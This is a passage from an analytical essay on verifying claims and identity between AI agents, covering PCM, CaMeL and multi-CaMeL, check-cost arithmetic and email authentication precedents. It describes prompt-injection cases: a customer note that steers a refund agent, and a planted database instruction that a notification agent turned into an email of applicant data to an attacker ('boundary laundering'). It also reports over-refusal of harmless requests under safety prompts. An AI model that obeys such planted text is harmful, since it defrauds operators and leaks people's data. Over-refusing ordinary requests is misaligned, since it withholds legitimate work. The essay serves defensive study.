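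The combination of AP2, log receipts and signed HTTP messages still let through 365 lies, about half of the total. More signatures don't help if none of them comes from a party that witnessed the event, or if no rule connects the event to the claim.

### How far to trust the numbers

Ghosh designed PCM, wrote the lies and ran the test. The comparison with plain A2A is almost true by definition, since A2A has no way to check claims and must accept all 712 lies. Ghosh also chose the mix of lies, and well over half concern tests, hosts and files, for which AP2 offers no guarantees. A benchmark of fraudulent purchases would presumably have favoured AP2. The totals therefore indicate what each protocol covers, but B can't use them to estimate how many lies to expect in practice.

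Ghosh also modeled the rival protocols from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results, instead of running their actual software. The AP2 model probably makes AP2 look better than it is. It rejected 63 approval lies only because the dataset lacked values that the model needed, and counting those as accepted raises the total from 504 to 567. The model also rejected 16 honest messages, eight of them because of a limitation in the model itself.

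PCM's 10 accepted lies come from a second run. In the first, it accepted 23 out of 687. Ghosh then fixed several faults, including one that had let an approval for $5 support a request for $50, and added messages to test the fixes. Finding such bugs is a good use of a benchmark, but the second run mostly reused the messages Ghosh had used to repair the system, so new lies written by someone else would be a fairer test.

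The count of 10 also depends on what B does with unproven claims. PCM rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as acceptable but unproven. A receiver that also pays on the unproven claims accepts 86 lies, or 12%. This is still far fewer than under the other protocols, but the operator has to enforce the distinction between proven and unproven claims.

Before the first run, Ghosh wrote down four hypotheses in a note with no public timestamp. Two failed. Ghosh expected PCM to accept no lies, but it accepted 10. Ghosh also expected it to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, but it proved 76 of 78, or about 97%. In both misses, the agent had truthfully claimed to reach a host, but the host had replied "not found", and PCM treated the error as a failure to connect. The other two hypotheses held. PCM never proved a claim that rested only on an agent's own report, and two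 verifiers, written separately but within the same project, agreed on every message.

### What a proven claim leaves out

All 10 accepted lies used evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing run of a test suite, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM proves that an event happened, but a later event may have reversed its effect. If Alice changes her mind ten minutes after approving the refund, the record of her approval is still valid, and PCM can't revoke her grant before it expires.

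B can refuse evidence older than a minute or two, which narrows the gap. Ghosh also plans a version in which the sender must include every record from the event up to the moment of sending, so that a later failure can't stay hidden. That version would cover only the sender's own session, and another agent could still change the code in the meantime.

For the same reason, PCM can't prove that something did not happen. A chooses which records to send, so it can't show that nobody has already refunded order 81, and B has to check the payment system.

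PCM also requires B to trust the signer instead of A. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log entries for every agent that uses the signer. If A's own company runs the signer, B is relying on that company's honesty. This is reasonable when the danger is a customer's note that hijacks A's model, because the signer contains no language model to hijack. To guard against deception by the company itself, B would need a signer run by an outsider.

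PCM's largest limit is that it covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a particular file. Even these can establish less than B needs. A test command can succeed without running any tests, and reaching the right host doesn't make the customer's note on the order true.

Much of what agents tell one another doesn't fit any of the four. A might advise B that the customer seems honest, that one supplier is better than another, or that a contract is low-risk. No record of an event can settle whether such a judgement is right. A log of the documents A read and the model it consulted might expose careless work, but B would still have to decide how good A's judgement is, and A's record on similar questions is better evidence of that than any signature.

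### Tracking where text came from

PCM limits what B will believe, no matter what has gone wrong inside A. Other designs try to keep the customer's note from steering A. Inside A, they label each piece of data by its origin and restrict what it may influence.

FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced, gives data one label for whether it is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$) and another for whether it is public or secret. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

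$$\mathrm{label}(x \text{ combined with } y) = \mathrm{label}(x) \sqcup \mathrm{label}(y), \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

Ordinary code then checks the labels before each tool call. It could, for example, refuse any refund whose amount comes from untrusted text.

Language models make such tracking difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional methods follow data through the steps of a program, but a model can paraphrase, summarize or translate what it reads. A's message about Alice may share no phrases with the note it is based on. A cautious system can label as untrusted everything a model writes after reading the note, but then almost everything an agent does soon becomes untrusted.

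CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this with two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. For order 81, the program might fetch the order, extract the customer's complaint, look up the approval and send a request to B. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts the complaint from the notes field. The planner never receives the note, so the note can't add a step to the program.

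A CaMeL planner can't change its plan after it sees the data, but FIDES is more flexible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that an agent under FIDES can choose to read the hidden text, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the system then restricts what it may do.

These defences work well on standard tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed list. Its attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. They succeeded no more than 4.4% of the time against any of nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or a rival defence, DRIFT.

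### Text that a trusted agent passes on

CaMeL protects one agent, and its protection can fail when that agent talks to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

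The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Order 81 would be an example if A copied the customer's note into its request and B took the request as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that some user request will expose this weakness in any hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data, if the agents can pass tool results along.

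The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and separate, labelled data. The instruction may contain only text that doesn't depend on any tool's output, and an interpreter (the program that runs the planner's code) enforces this. Everything else goes in the data. Agent A might send agent B the instruction "process the refund described in the attached data", with the order number, the amount and the customer's note in the data. B's planner receives only the instruction, and the data keeps its labels.

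Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with 949 attack runs for each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
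| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the successful attacks, and the two versions of CaMeL differ by only about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. The mechanism is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than that small difference, because boundary laundering explained every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no defence, but this doesn't show that the model is safe, because the benchmark didn't adapt its attacks to each model. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

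Fixed plans also make agents less useful. On industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the strongest models. In some failures, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead. The agent above it carried on because its plan had no step for detecting the substitution.

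The guarantee also depends on complete tracking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking, one of which multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose A's program sets the decision to "pay", then changes it to "hold" if the note doesn't mention an approval. If the note does mention one, the line that changes the decision never runs, so "pay" keeps its trusted label even though the customer's text determined the outcome.

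In Multi-CaMeL, verifying a sender doesn't make its messages more trusted. B treats the note as untrusted however reliable A is, because the label stays attached to the text. But the design assumes a hierarchy in which every agent runs the same interpreter. If A and B belong to different companies, B can't see whether A's interpreter separated the instruction from the data correctly. A's operator could attest that A runs the right interpreter, or a PCM-style signer could record where each value came from, but PCM has no claim type for this yet.

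Tracking also doesn't determine whether a claim is true. If A plans to request a refund whenever the order mentions an approval, the customer's note triggers the refund without adding any new step. Multi-CaMeL permits this because outside data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. The experiments also ran without rules about which data a tool may use. A rule that refunds can't depend on customer text would stop the fraud, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that such rules can also block legitimate requests. B can require Alice's signed record of her approval instead of relying on the customer's text. But the customer may be the only source for a claim that the goods arrived broken, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

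## Whether trusting verified agents lowers the cost of security

Deciding whether to believe a customer costs money. B can have another model check the claim, ask a person to look at photographs of the broken goods, or hold the refund until somebody finds out more. Each of these takes time, and each will sometimes turn away an honest customer. Step 5 of the argument for trusting verified senders is that higher baseline trust lets B skip checks it would otherwise run. Step 6, the last, is that skipping them saves more than the combined cost of the credentials and the extra losses from bad messages that get through.

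### What the checks cost

Verifying identity takes very little time or money. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a checkpoint for requests between organizations. It verifies the sender's signature and certificate, compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, applies a few rules to each tool call, and writes a signed log entry. On one laptop, the signature and certificate checks took 151 microseconds on average, and the whole set took 174. The timing excludes hashing the system prompt, and nothing was sent over a network. About 5,700 full sets of checks would fit in the time of a one-second call to a language model. At an assumed but ordinary price of five cents per processor-hour, a million sets would cost about a quarter of a cent.

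Proving a claim takes more data and time than proving identity, though still not much. Ghosh reports that messages in PCM, the scheme that backs claims with signed records, have a median size of 1.9 to 11.7 kilobytes, depending on what they claim. That is roughly 4 to 16 times the size of the same request without proof. B's code verifies a message in about a millisecond, and B's model doesn't need to read the records, so they don't add to the cost of running the model. The noticeable delay is about one second, while A waits for the signer to publish a log summary that covers its records. That delay matters little for a refund, but a job that passes through twenty agents, each waiting for fresh records, takes about twenty seconds longer.

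Containing an agent also slows it very little. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, each isolated from the machine it runs on. The isolation adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, but this hardly matters because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. The figures are approximate and come from Maiti, who designed the system.

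The table lists these alongside the larger costs. The price of human review is illustrative and assumes two minutes of work at $30 an hour.

| Cost | Rough size | Could B save it by trusting verified senders? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate check | 0.15 milliseconds | No, because the trust depends on it |
| Issuing, replacing and revoking keys | Mostly staff time, rarely measured | No, credentials add this cost |
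| Isolating the agent | 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection | No, it limits damage from B itself |
| PCM evidence | 1 millisecond to verify, about 1 second to obtain | Yes |
| Screening by another model | Usually a second or more, plus the model's fee | Yes |
| Human review | About $1 | Yes |
| Legitimate work wrongly blocked | From almost nothing to a third of unusual requests | Yes |

Most of the work B could save is therefore examining content, which an identity check doesn't do. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack against five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and added their defences one at a time. With all of them on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92%, compared with 91%). But the share of prompt injections stopped barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Whether an injection succeeded depended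 on the model. Two models stopped none, and another stopped 93%.

If an operator saw the overall improvement and switched off content screening for verified agents, they would remove the only protection against the attack that the credentials didn't affect. A signature check alone also catches few lies. In Ghosh's test, a receiver that checked only the signature on each PCM message accepted 643 of the 712 lies in the benchmark.

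### The security tax

Wrongly blocked work is the hardest drawback of security to see, because nobody complains when an agent quietly declines a request. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a malicious instruction, and the attack succeeded if the laboratory's robot was eventually told to mix chemicals that explode. The agents usually rewrote the instruction as they passed it on, so it reached the next agent as an ordinary message from a co-worker.

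Two of the defences added safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The other two planted a false memory of having once handled a malicious request safely. Peigné and colleagues call this memory a vaccine. To measure the side effects, they separately gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
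|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to resist and stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With safety instructions telling it to resist, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The false memories did not measurably reduce acceptance of harmless requests, and one of them gave the best protection of all the defences. The experiment therefore shows that some defences make agents reject more harmless requests, but not that every defence must.

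*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the security tax as a general trade-off in which stronger controls reduce harm but worsen collaboration and task performance. This claim is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment used agents' willingness to accept odd requests as a proxy for collaboration and didn't measure whether the laboratory got its work done. It also covered only one setting and one kind of damage, using attacks that Peigné and colleagues call simple. Current models may well be better at telling an odd request from a dangerous one.

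Credentials would let agents be less suspicious of verified colleagues than of strangers, but in this laboratory the dangerous messages came from colleagues. If all seven agents had signed their messages, every rewritten version of the malicious instruction would have carried a valid signature. Relaxing suspicion of verified colleagues would have restored cooperation, but it would also have removed the agents' defence against that instruction.

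### When a check pays for itself

Whether B should run a particular check depends on the chance $p$ that a message is bad, the loss $L$ if B acts on a bad message, and the cost $c$ of the check. It also depends on the share $d$ of bad messages the check catches, the share $f$ of good messages it wrongly blocks, and the value $V$ of each good message.

Without the check, B expects to lose $pL$ per message. With it, B pays $c$, still loses $p(1-d)L$ to the bad messages it misses, and loses $(1-p)fV$ in good work. The check pays when

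$$pL > c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fV,$$

which simplifies to

$$p\,(dL + fV) > c + fV, \quad\text{or}\quad p > p^{*} = \frac{c+fV}{dL+fV}.$$

With the illustrative values $d = 0.9$, $c = \$0.02$, $f = 0.01$ and $V = \$2$, $p^{*}$ for the $120 refund is 0.04 divided by 108.02, or about 1 in 2,700. For a lookup that would cost B $0.50 if it went wrong, $p^{*}$ is about 1 in 12.

| What A asks for | Check | The check pays if more messages are bad than |
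|---|---|---|
| $120 refund | Automated, $0.02, 1% false alarms | 1 in 2,700 |
| $120 refund | Automated, $0.02, 7% false alarms, 93% caught | 1 in 700 |
| $120 refund | Human review at $1 | 1 in 106 |
| $0.50 lookup | Automated, $0.02, 1% false alarms | 1 in 12 |
| $0.50 lookup | Human review at $1 | Never |

The second row uses the error rates that Gao and colleagues measured for their attention-based detector on tool use, not on messages. At those rates, false alarms cost B $0.14 per good message, seven times the price of running the detector. An operator may therefore save more with a detector that raises fewer false alarms than with a faster one.

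A credential saves money only if it moves $p$ across the threshold. Suppose 1 in 50 messages from unverified agents is bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 from verified agents. B should skip the check for everybody on the $0.50 lookup, because both rates are far below the threshold of 1 in 12, and check everybody on the $120 refund, because both are above the threshold of 1 in 2,700. With these numbers, the credential changes B's decision only when the possible loss is between about $2.20 and $44.

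That range could still include much ordinary business, and step 5 holds within it. But underestimating $p$ can cost B far more than overestimating it. If verified agents send one bad refund request in 10,000, B saves about 3 cents per request by skipping the check. If the true rate is 1 in 100, skipping it loses B about $1.04 per request, 36 times as much. Even a small chance that A has been hijacked can account for most of $p$. If there is a 1% chance that A is in a state where 5% of its requests are bad, $p$ is at least 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold however well A behaves the rest of the time.

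### How much checking trust removes

No published experiment seems to have measured how much a multi-agent system saves by relying on verified identity. Otsuka and colleagues noted in early 2026 that the field had no baseline figures even for the overhead of verification at the scale of working agent systems. The timings available so far come from single-machine benchmarks and one company's nine agents.

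The closest evidence is about trust built on experience. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), four agents played repeated rounds of a survival game. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it, and if no agent submits anything in a round, the game kills one at random. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that controlled whether its answers were right.

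The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the no-memory column, the model had no record of earlier games.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
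| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when the team had a good record. This supports step 5, since agents do pay for fewer checks when they have a reason to trust, which saves them coins. The saving was also easily lost. After one early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did with no memory.

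However, very little of the reduction in checks came from trusting the scripted teammate. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on that teammate, or roughly one every five games, so nearly all the checks it later dropped were on other copies of itself. Even for Opus, the scripted teammate accounts for less than a third of the reduction. The experiment is better read as a measure of how agents relax their checking in a team that works well than of how they come to trust a particular partner.

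None of the agents had credentials, and none was trying to profit from the reduced checking. The scripted teammate failed on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone was watching. When it failed twice after three good games, Opus raised its checking from 1.33 to 2.51 per game. That is a sensible response to a mistake that shows up quickly, but fraudulent refunds usually take longer to surface.

Chen also argues that too much checking is itself dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly, rarely submitted an answer, and survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of its deaths came from games in which nobody acted. But the penalty for hesitating in the game is death, and Flash is an older and weaker model that might have done badly for other reasons. Delaying a refund does much less harm because it only annoys a customer, though an agent that responds to outages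 or stops a fraud in progress is in a situation closer to Chen's game.

An experiment on step 6 would need to run the same workload with and without an exemption for verified agents, count every cost in both runs, and include an attacker who knows about the exemption. The attacker matters most because attackers can change $p$, which has so far been treated as fixed.

### An attacker who knows who is exempt

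Suppose an attacker gains $G$ from each bad message that gets through and pays $k$ to send it through a verified agent. B checks a share $q$ of verified agents' messages and catches a bad one with probability $d$ when it checks. The message gets through with probability $1-qd$, so the attack stops paying when

$$(1-qd)\,G \le k, \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \frac{1-k/G}{d}.$$

For a $120 refund and $d = 0.9$, this gives the following.

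| Attacker's cost per message | Share of messages B must check |
|---|---|
| $0 | Checking every message isn't enough |
| $12 | 100% |
| $60 | 56% |
| $108 | 11% |
| $120 or more | None |

The best argument for credentials in step 6 is that they reduce how much B has to check. If the only way to send messages as A is to break into protected hardware, $k$ is large, and B can check a small random sample and save most of the cost of checking. A credential that raises $k$ from $12 to $108 cuts the necessary checking by almost 90%.

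The customer on order 81 only had to type a sentence into a notes field, so $k$ is back near zero, and the table shows no level of checking by B that would deter them. A grant can still help by limiting $G$, and a rule that refuses any refund without Alice's signed approval can help by pushing $d$ close to 1 for requests that lack it.

A penalty can help too. If a caught attacker also loses $F$, the condition becomes

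$$(1-qd)\,G \le k + qdF.$$

With $k = 0$ and a quarter of messages checked, a $120 fraud is no longer profitable once the penalty reaches about $413. But the penalty has to fall on the person who planted the text, and verified identity only identifies A. If B blocks A and the customer opens another order, the penalty $F$ is zero.

Somebody who has taken over A completely can send many bad requests, and then the cost of the takeover is spread over all of them. If B disables A as soon as it catches one, the attacker can expect this many successes first:

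$$\frac{1-qd}{qd}.$$

If B checks every request, an attacker who takes over A can expect about 0.11 refunds, or $13. If B checks only one request in ten because A is verified, the attacker can expect about ten refunds, or $1,213. An exemption that looks harmless for a single message can therefore make a takeover worth the effort.

In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss analysed an earlier case of this problem, the computer system that selected US airline passengers for extra searches according to a profile. A terrorist group could send its members on trial flights carrying nothing forbidden, then choose for the attack only those who had passed several times without being selected. Keeping the profile secret would not prevent this, because each member would still learn whether security staff had stopped them. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that such a system could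 catch fewer attackers than searching the same number of people at random.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose B receives 1,000 messages, 60 of them from unverified agents, and can check 100. If it picks at random, every message has a 10% chance of being checked. If it checks all 60 unverified messages first, it has 40 checks left for the 940 verified ones, so each of those has a 4.3% chance. An attacker with a verified agent is then less than half as likely to be checked. The attacker can easily find out how often its agent is checked by sending harmless messages and timing the replies, because each check requires an extra model call, which delays the reply.

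The attack in *Carnival Booth* depends on a group that can probe the screening with several members and choose among them. If credentials are expensive and agents are hard to hijack, it makes sense to spend a limited budget on screening strangers more closely. If either condition fails, B does better to choose what to check by the amount at stake and add some random checks that apply regardless of credentials. Attackers can adapt to that too, for example by splitting a $120 fraud into sixty $2 requests, so the code has to keep running totals.

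Some websites already skip security checks for agents they think they recognize. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a finding by the security company DataDome that roughly 80% of the sites it tested let fake agent identities through. Credentials would stop that kind of impersonation, but anyone who hijacked a genuine agent would still avoid the checks.

### The precedent of email

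Email has a similar but much longer history. Early email let anyone put any address in the "From" line. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a 2007 standard, the sending domain signs its messages. DMARC, introduced in 2012, lets domain owners tell receivers how to handle mail that has their domain in the "From" line but fails authentication.

Authentication let email filters reject some forgeries without examining the content. Gmail began doing this in 2008 with messages that gave eBay or PayPal as the sender but failed the check. Authentication also let filters keep a reliable record for each sending domain. Bradley Taylor of Google described in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) how Gmail used authenticated domains to decide which senders were spammers.

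Email providers still had to filter mail that passed authentication, because spammers registered their own domains and signed their spam correctly. Cloudflare, which sells email security, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of the standard authentication checks. Suppose 97% of wanted mail also passes (an invented figure). A pass then lowers the odds that a message is unwanted by only about 8%, while a failure multiplies them by almost four, so the check is mostly useful when a message fails it. Google's rules for bulk senders since 2024 reflect this by requiring low spam complaint rates as well as authentication.

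The closest parallel to a hijacked agent is lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over an employee's account and writes to the employee's colleagues. The mail comes from the right server and passes every authentication check. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Grant Ho and colleagues analyzed 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organizations. They found 154 hijacked accounts, which had sent phishing messages to about 100,000 people. In a random sample of the organizations, 14% had at least one such incident within seven months, and at least 11% of the attackers then compromised another employee's account.

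Barracuda, another seller of email filters, reported in 2024 that lateral phishing made up 42% of the targeted email attacks it detected at companies with 2,000 or more employees, and 2% at companies with up to 100. The obvious explanation is that an intruder at a large company can write to thousands of colleagues who will trust the compromised address. Both sellers profit when customers worry about phishing, and they count only the attacks their own products catch.

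Ho and colleagues built a detector for attacks sent from genuine accounts, and their results bear directly on step 6. The detector uses features such as how unusual the recipients and links are for that sender. It caught about 87% of the known attacks and raised fewer than four false alarms per million messages. At that rate, the term $fV$ in the threshold almost vanishes, and checking trusted senders costs little more than the computing. The detector is so accurate partly because it uses the sender's verified history. This suggests that B could use A's identity without skipping any checks, by learning what A's refund requests normally look like and examining the ones that differ. However, the customer's request for $120 might look entirely normal, in which case B wouldn't single it out.

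Agents are more vulnerable than email users in one respect. An attacker normally has to steal a password or a session to send mail from an employee's account, but can sometimes make A send a message of the attacker's choosing just by writing something that A will read.

### Cheaper transactions and zero trust

Advocates of verified identity mostly want to make it cheaper for two companies' agents to start trading, which is a different saving from the one in step 5. Before the agents can trade, somebody usually has to open accounts, check that the other company exists, and agree on who pays if something goes wrong. Suppose this costs $50 and each trade is worth $2 to the buyer. The buyer needs 25 trades to break even, so it won't make a single purchase from an unfamiliar seller. If each agent can present credentials that the other side accepts, and this cuts the cost to $1, the single purchase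 is worthwhile. Biometric Update reports a version of this argument in its account of Indicio, a company that sells such credentials, saying that cheaper verification could make small and cross-border transactions economical.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that every agent would need a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a person who can withdraw that authority. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. He argues that online shopping took off only once web encryption and the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust unfamiliar sites with their card numbers, and that agents now face the same barrier.

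This argument holds up well because it doesn't depend on B believing anything A says. The credential replaces a slower and more expensive way of finding out who A is, and B can still check A's claims. The padlock is a fair precedent because it let customers reach a shop's real website, but shops and banks still screen card payments for fraud, and phishing sites have padlocks too. Shikiar's other example, the chip on payment cards, made cards much harder to copy, but a good deal of fraud then moved to online purchases, which don't use the chip.

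*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), an economic model of agents that haggle over prices, predicts that buyers and sellers will adopt verification first in relationships with frequent or valuable dealings, so any savings may appear there first. This is consistent with fixed costs, since someone has to pay to issue and manage credentials before any trade takes place. The model also predicts that lasting, authenticated identities will reduce exploitation when the parties care about future business. Nobody has yet tested these predictions in real markets of agents.

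NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Scott Rose and colleagues, sets out the opposite approach, known as zero trust. A user or device does not get access just because it is inside the company's network or belongs to the company. The system assumes that an intruder may already be inside, and it decides on each request using current information about who is asking, the state of their device and how they have been behaving. For agents, Nguyen and Husain summarize the rule as checking every request where it arrives.

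The measurements suggest that this approach takes little computing. If an identity and permission check takes a fraction of a millisecond, B saves almost no time by remembering that A passed yesterday, and checking again means that a revoked credential stops working at the next request. Otsuka and colleagues worry that the number of handshakes grows with the square of the number of agents, which is true if every agent talks to every other. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and at Nguyen and Husain's speed, checking each pair once in both directions takes about two and a half minutes of computing. The worry is better founded for more elaborate proofs, such as the zero-knowledge proofs that some identity schemes use to hide a credential's contents, because they take far more computing.

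The larger drawback of zero trust may be that it keeps out useful agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that employees run useful agents that lack company credentials. When the network refuses these agents, people move the work to channels that nobody logs. Small firms and open-source projects face the same barrier, because the system admits agents based on whether their owners can afford identity management instead of how dangerous the agents are. Otsuka and colleagues suggest demanding strong credentials only where the risk is high. That is consistent with the threshold, which rises as the possible loss falls. In its own document, NIST also tells operators to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

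Zero trust and verified identity therefore conflict less than their names suggest, since both need signed credentials on every request, narrow permissions and fast revocation. They conflict when someone proposes giving A less scrutiny because it passed an earlier check. Zero trust, as NIST describes it, governs access and has no test for whether a statement is true.
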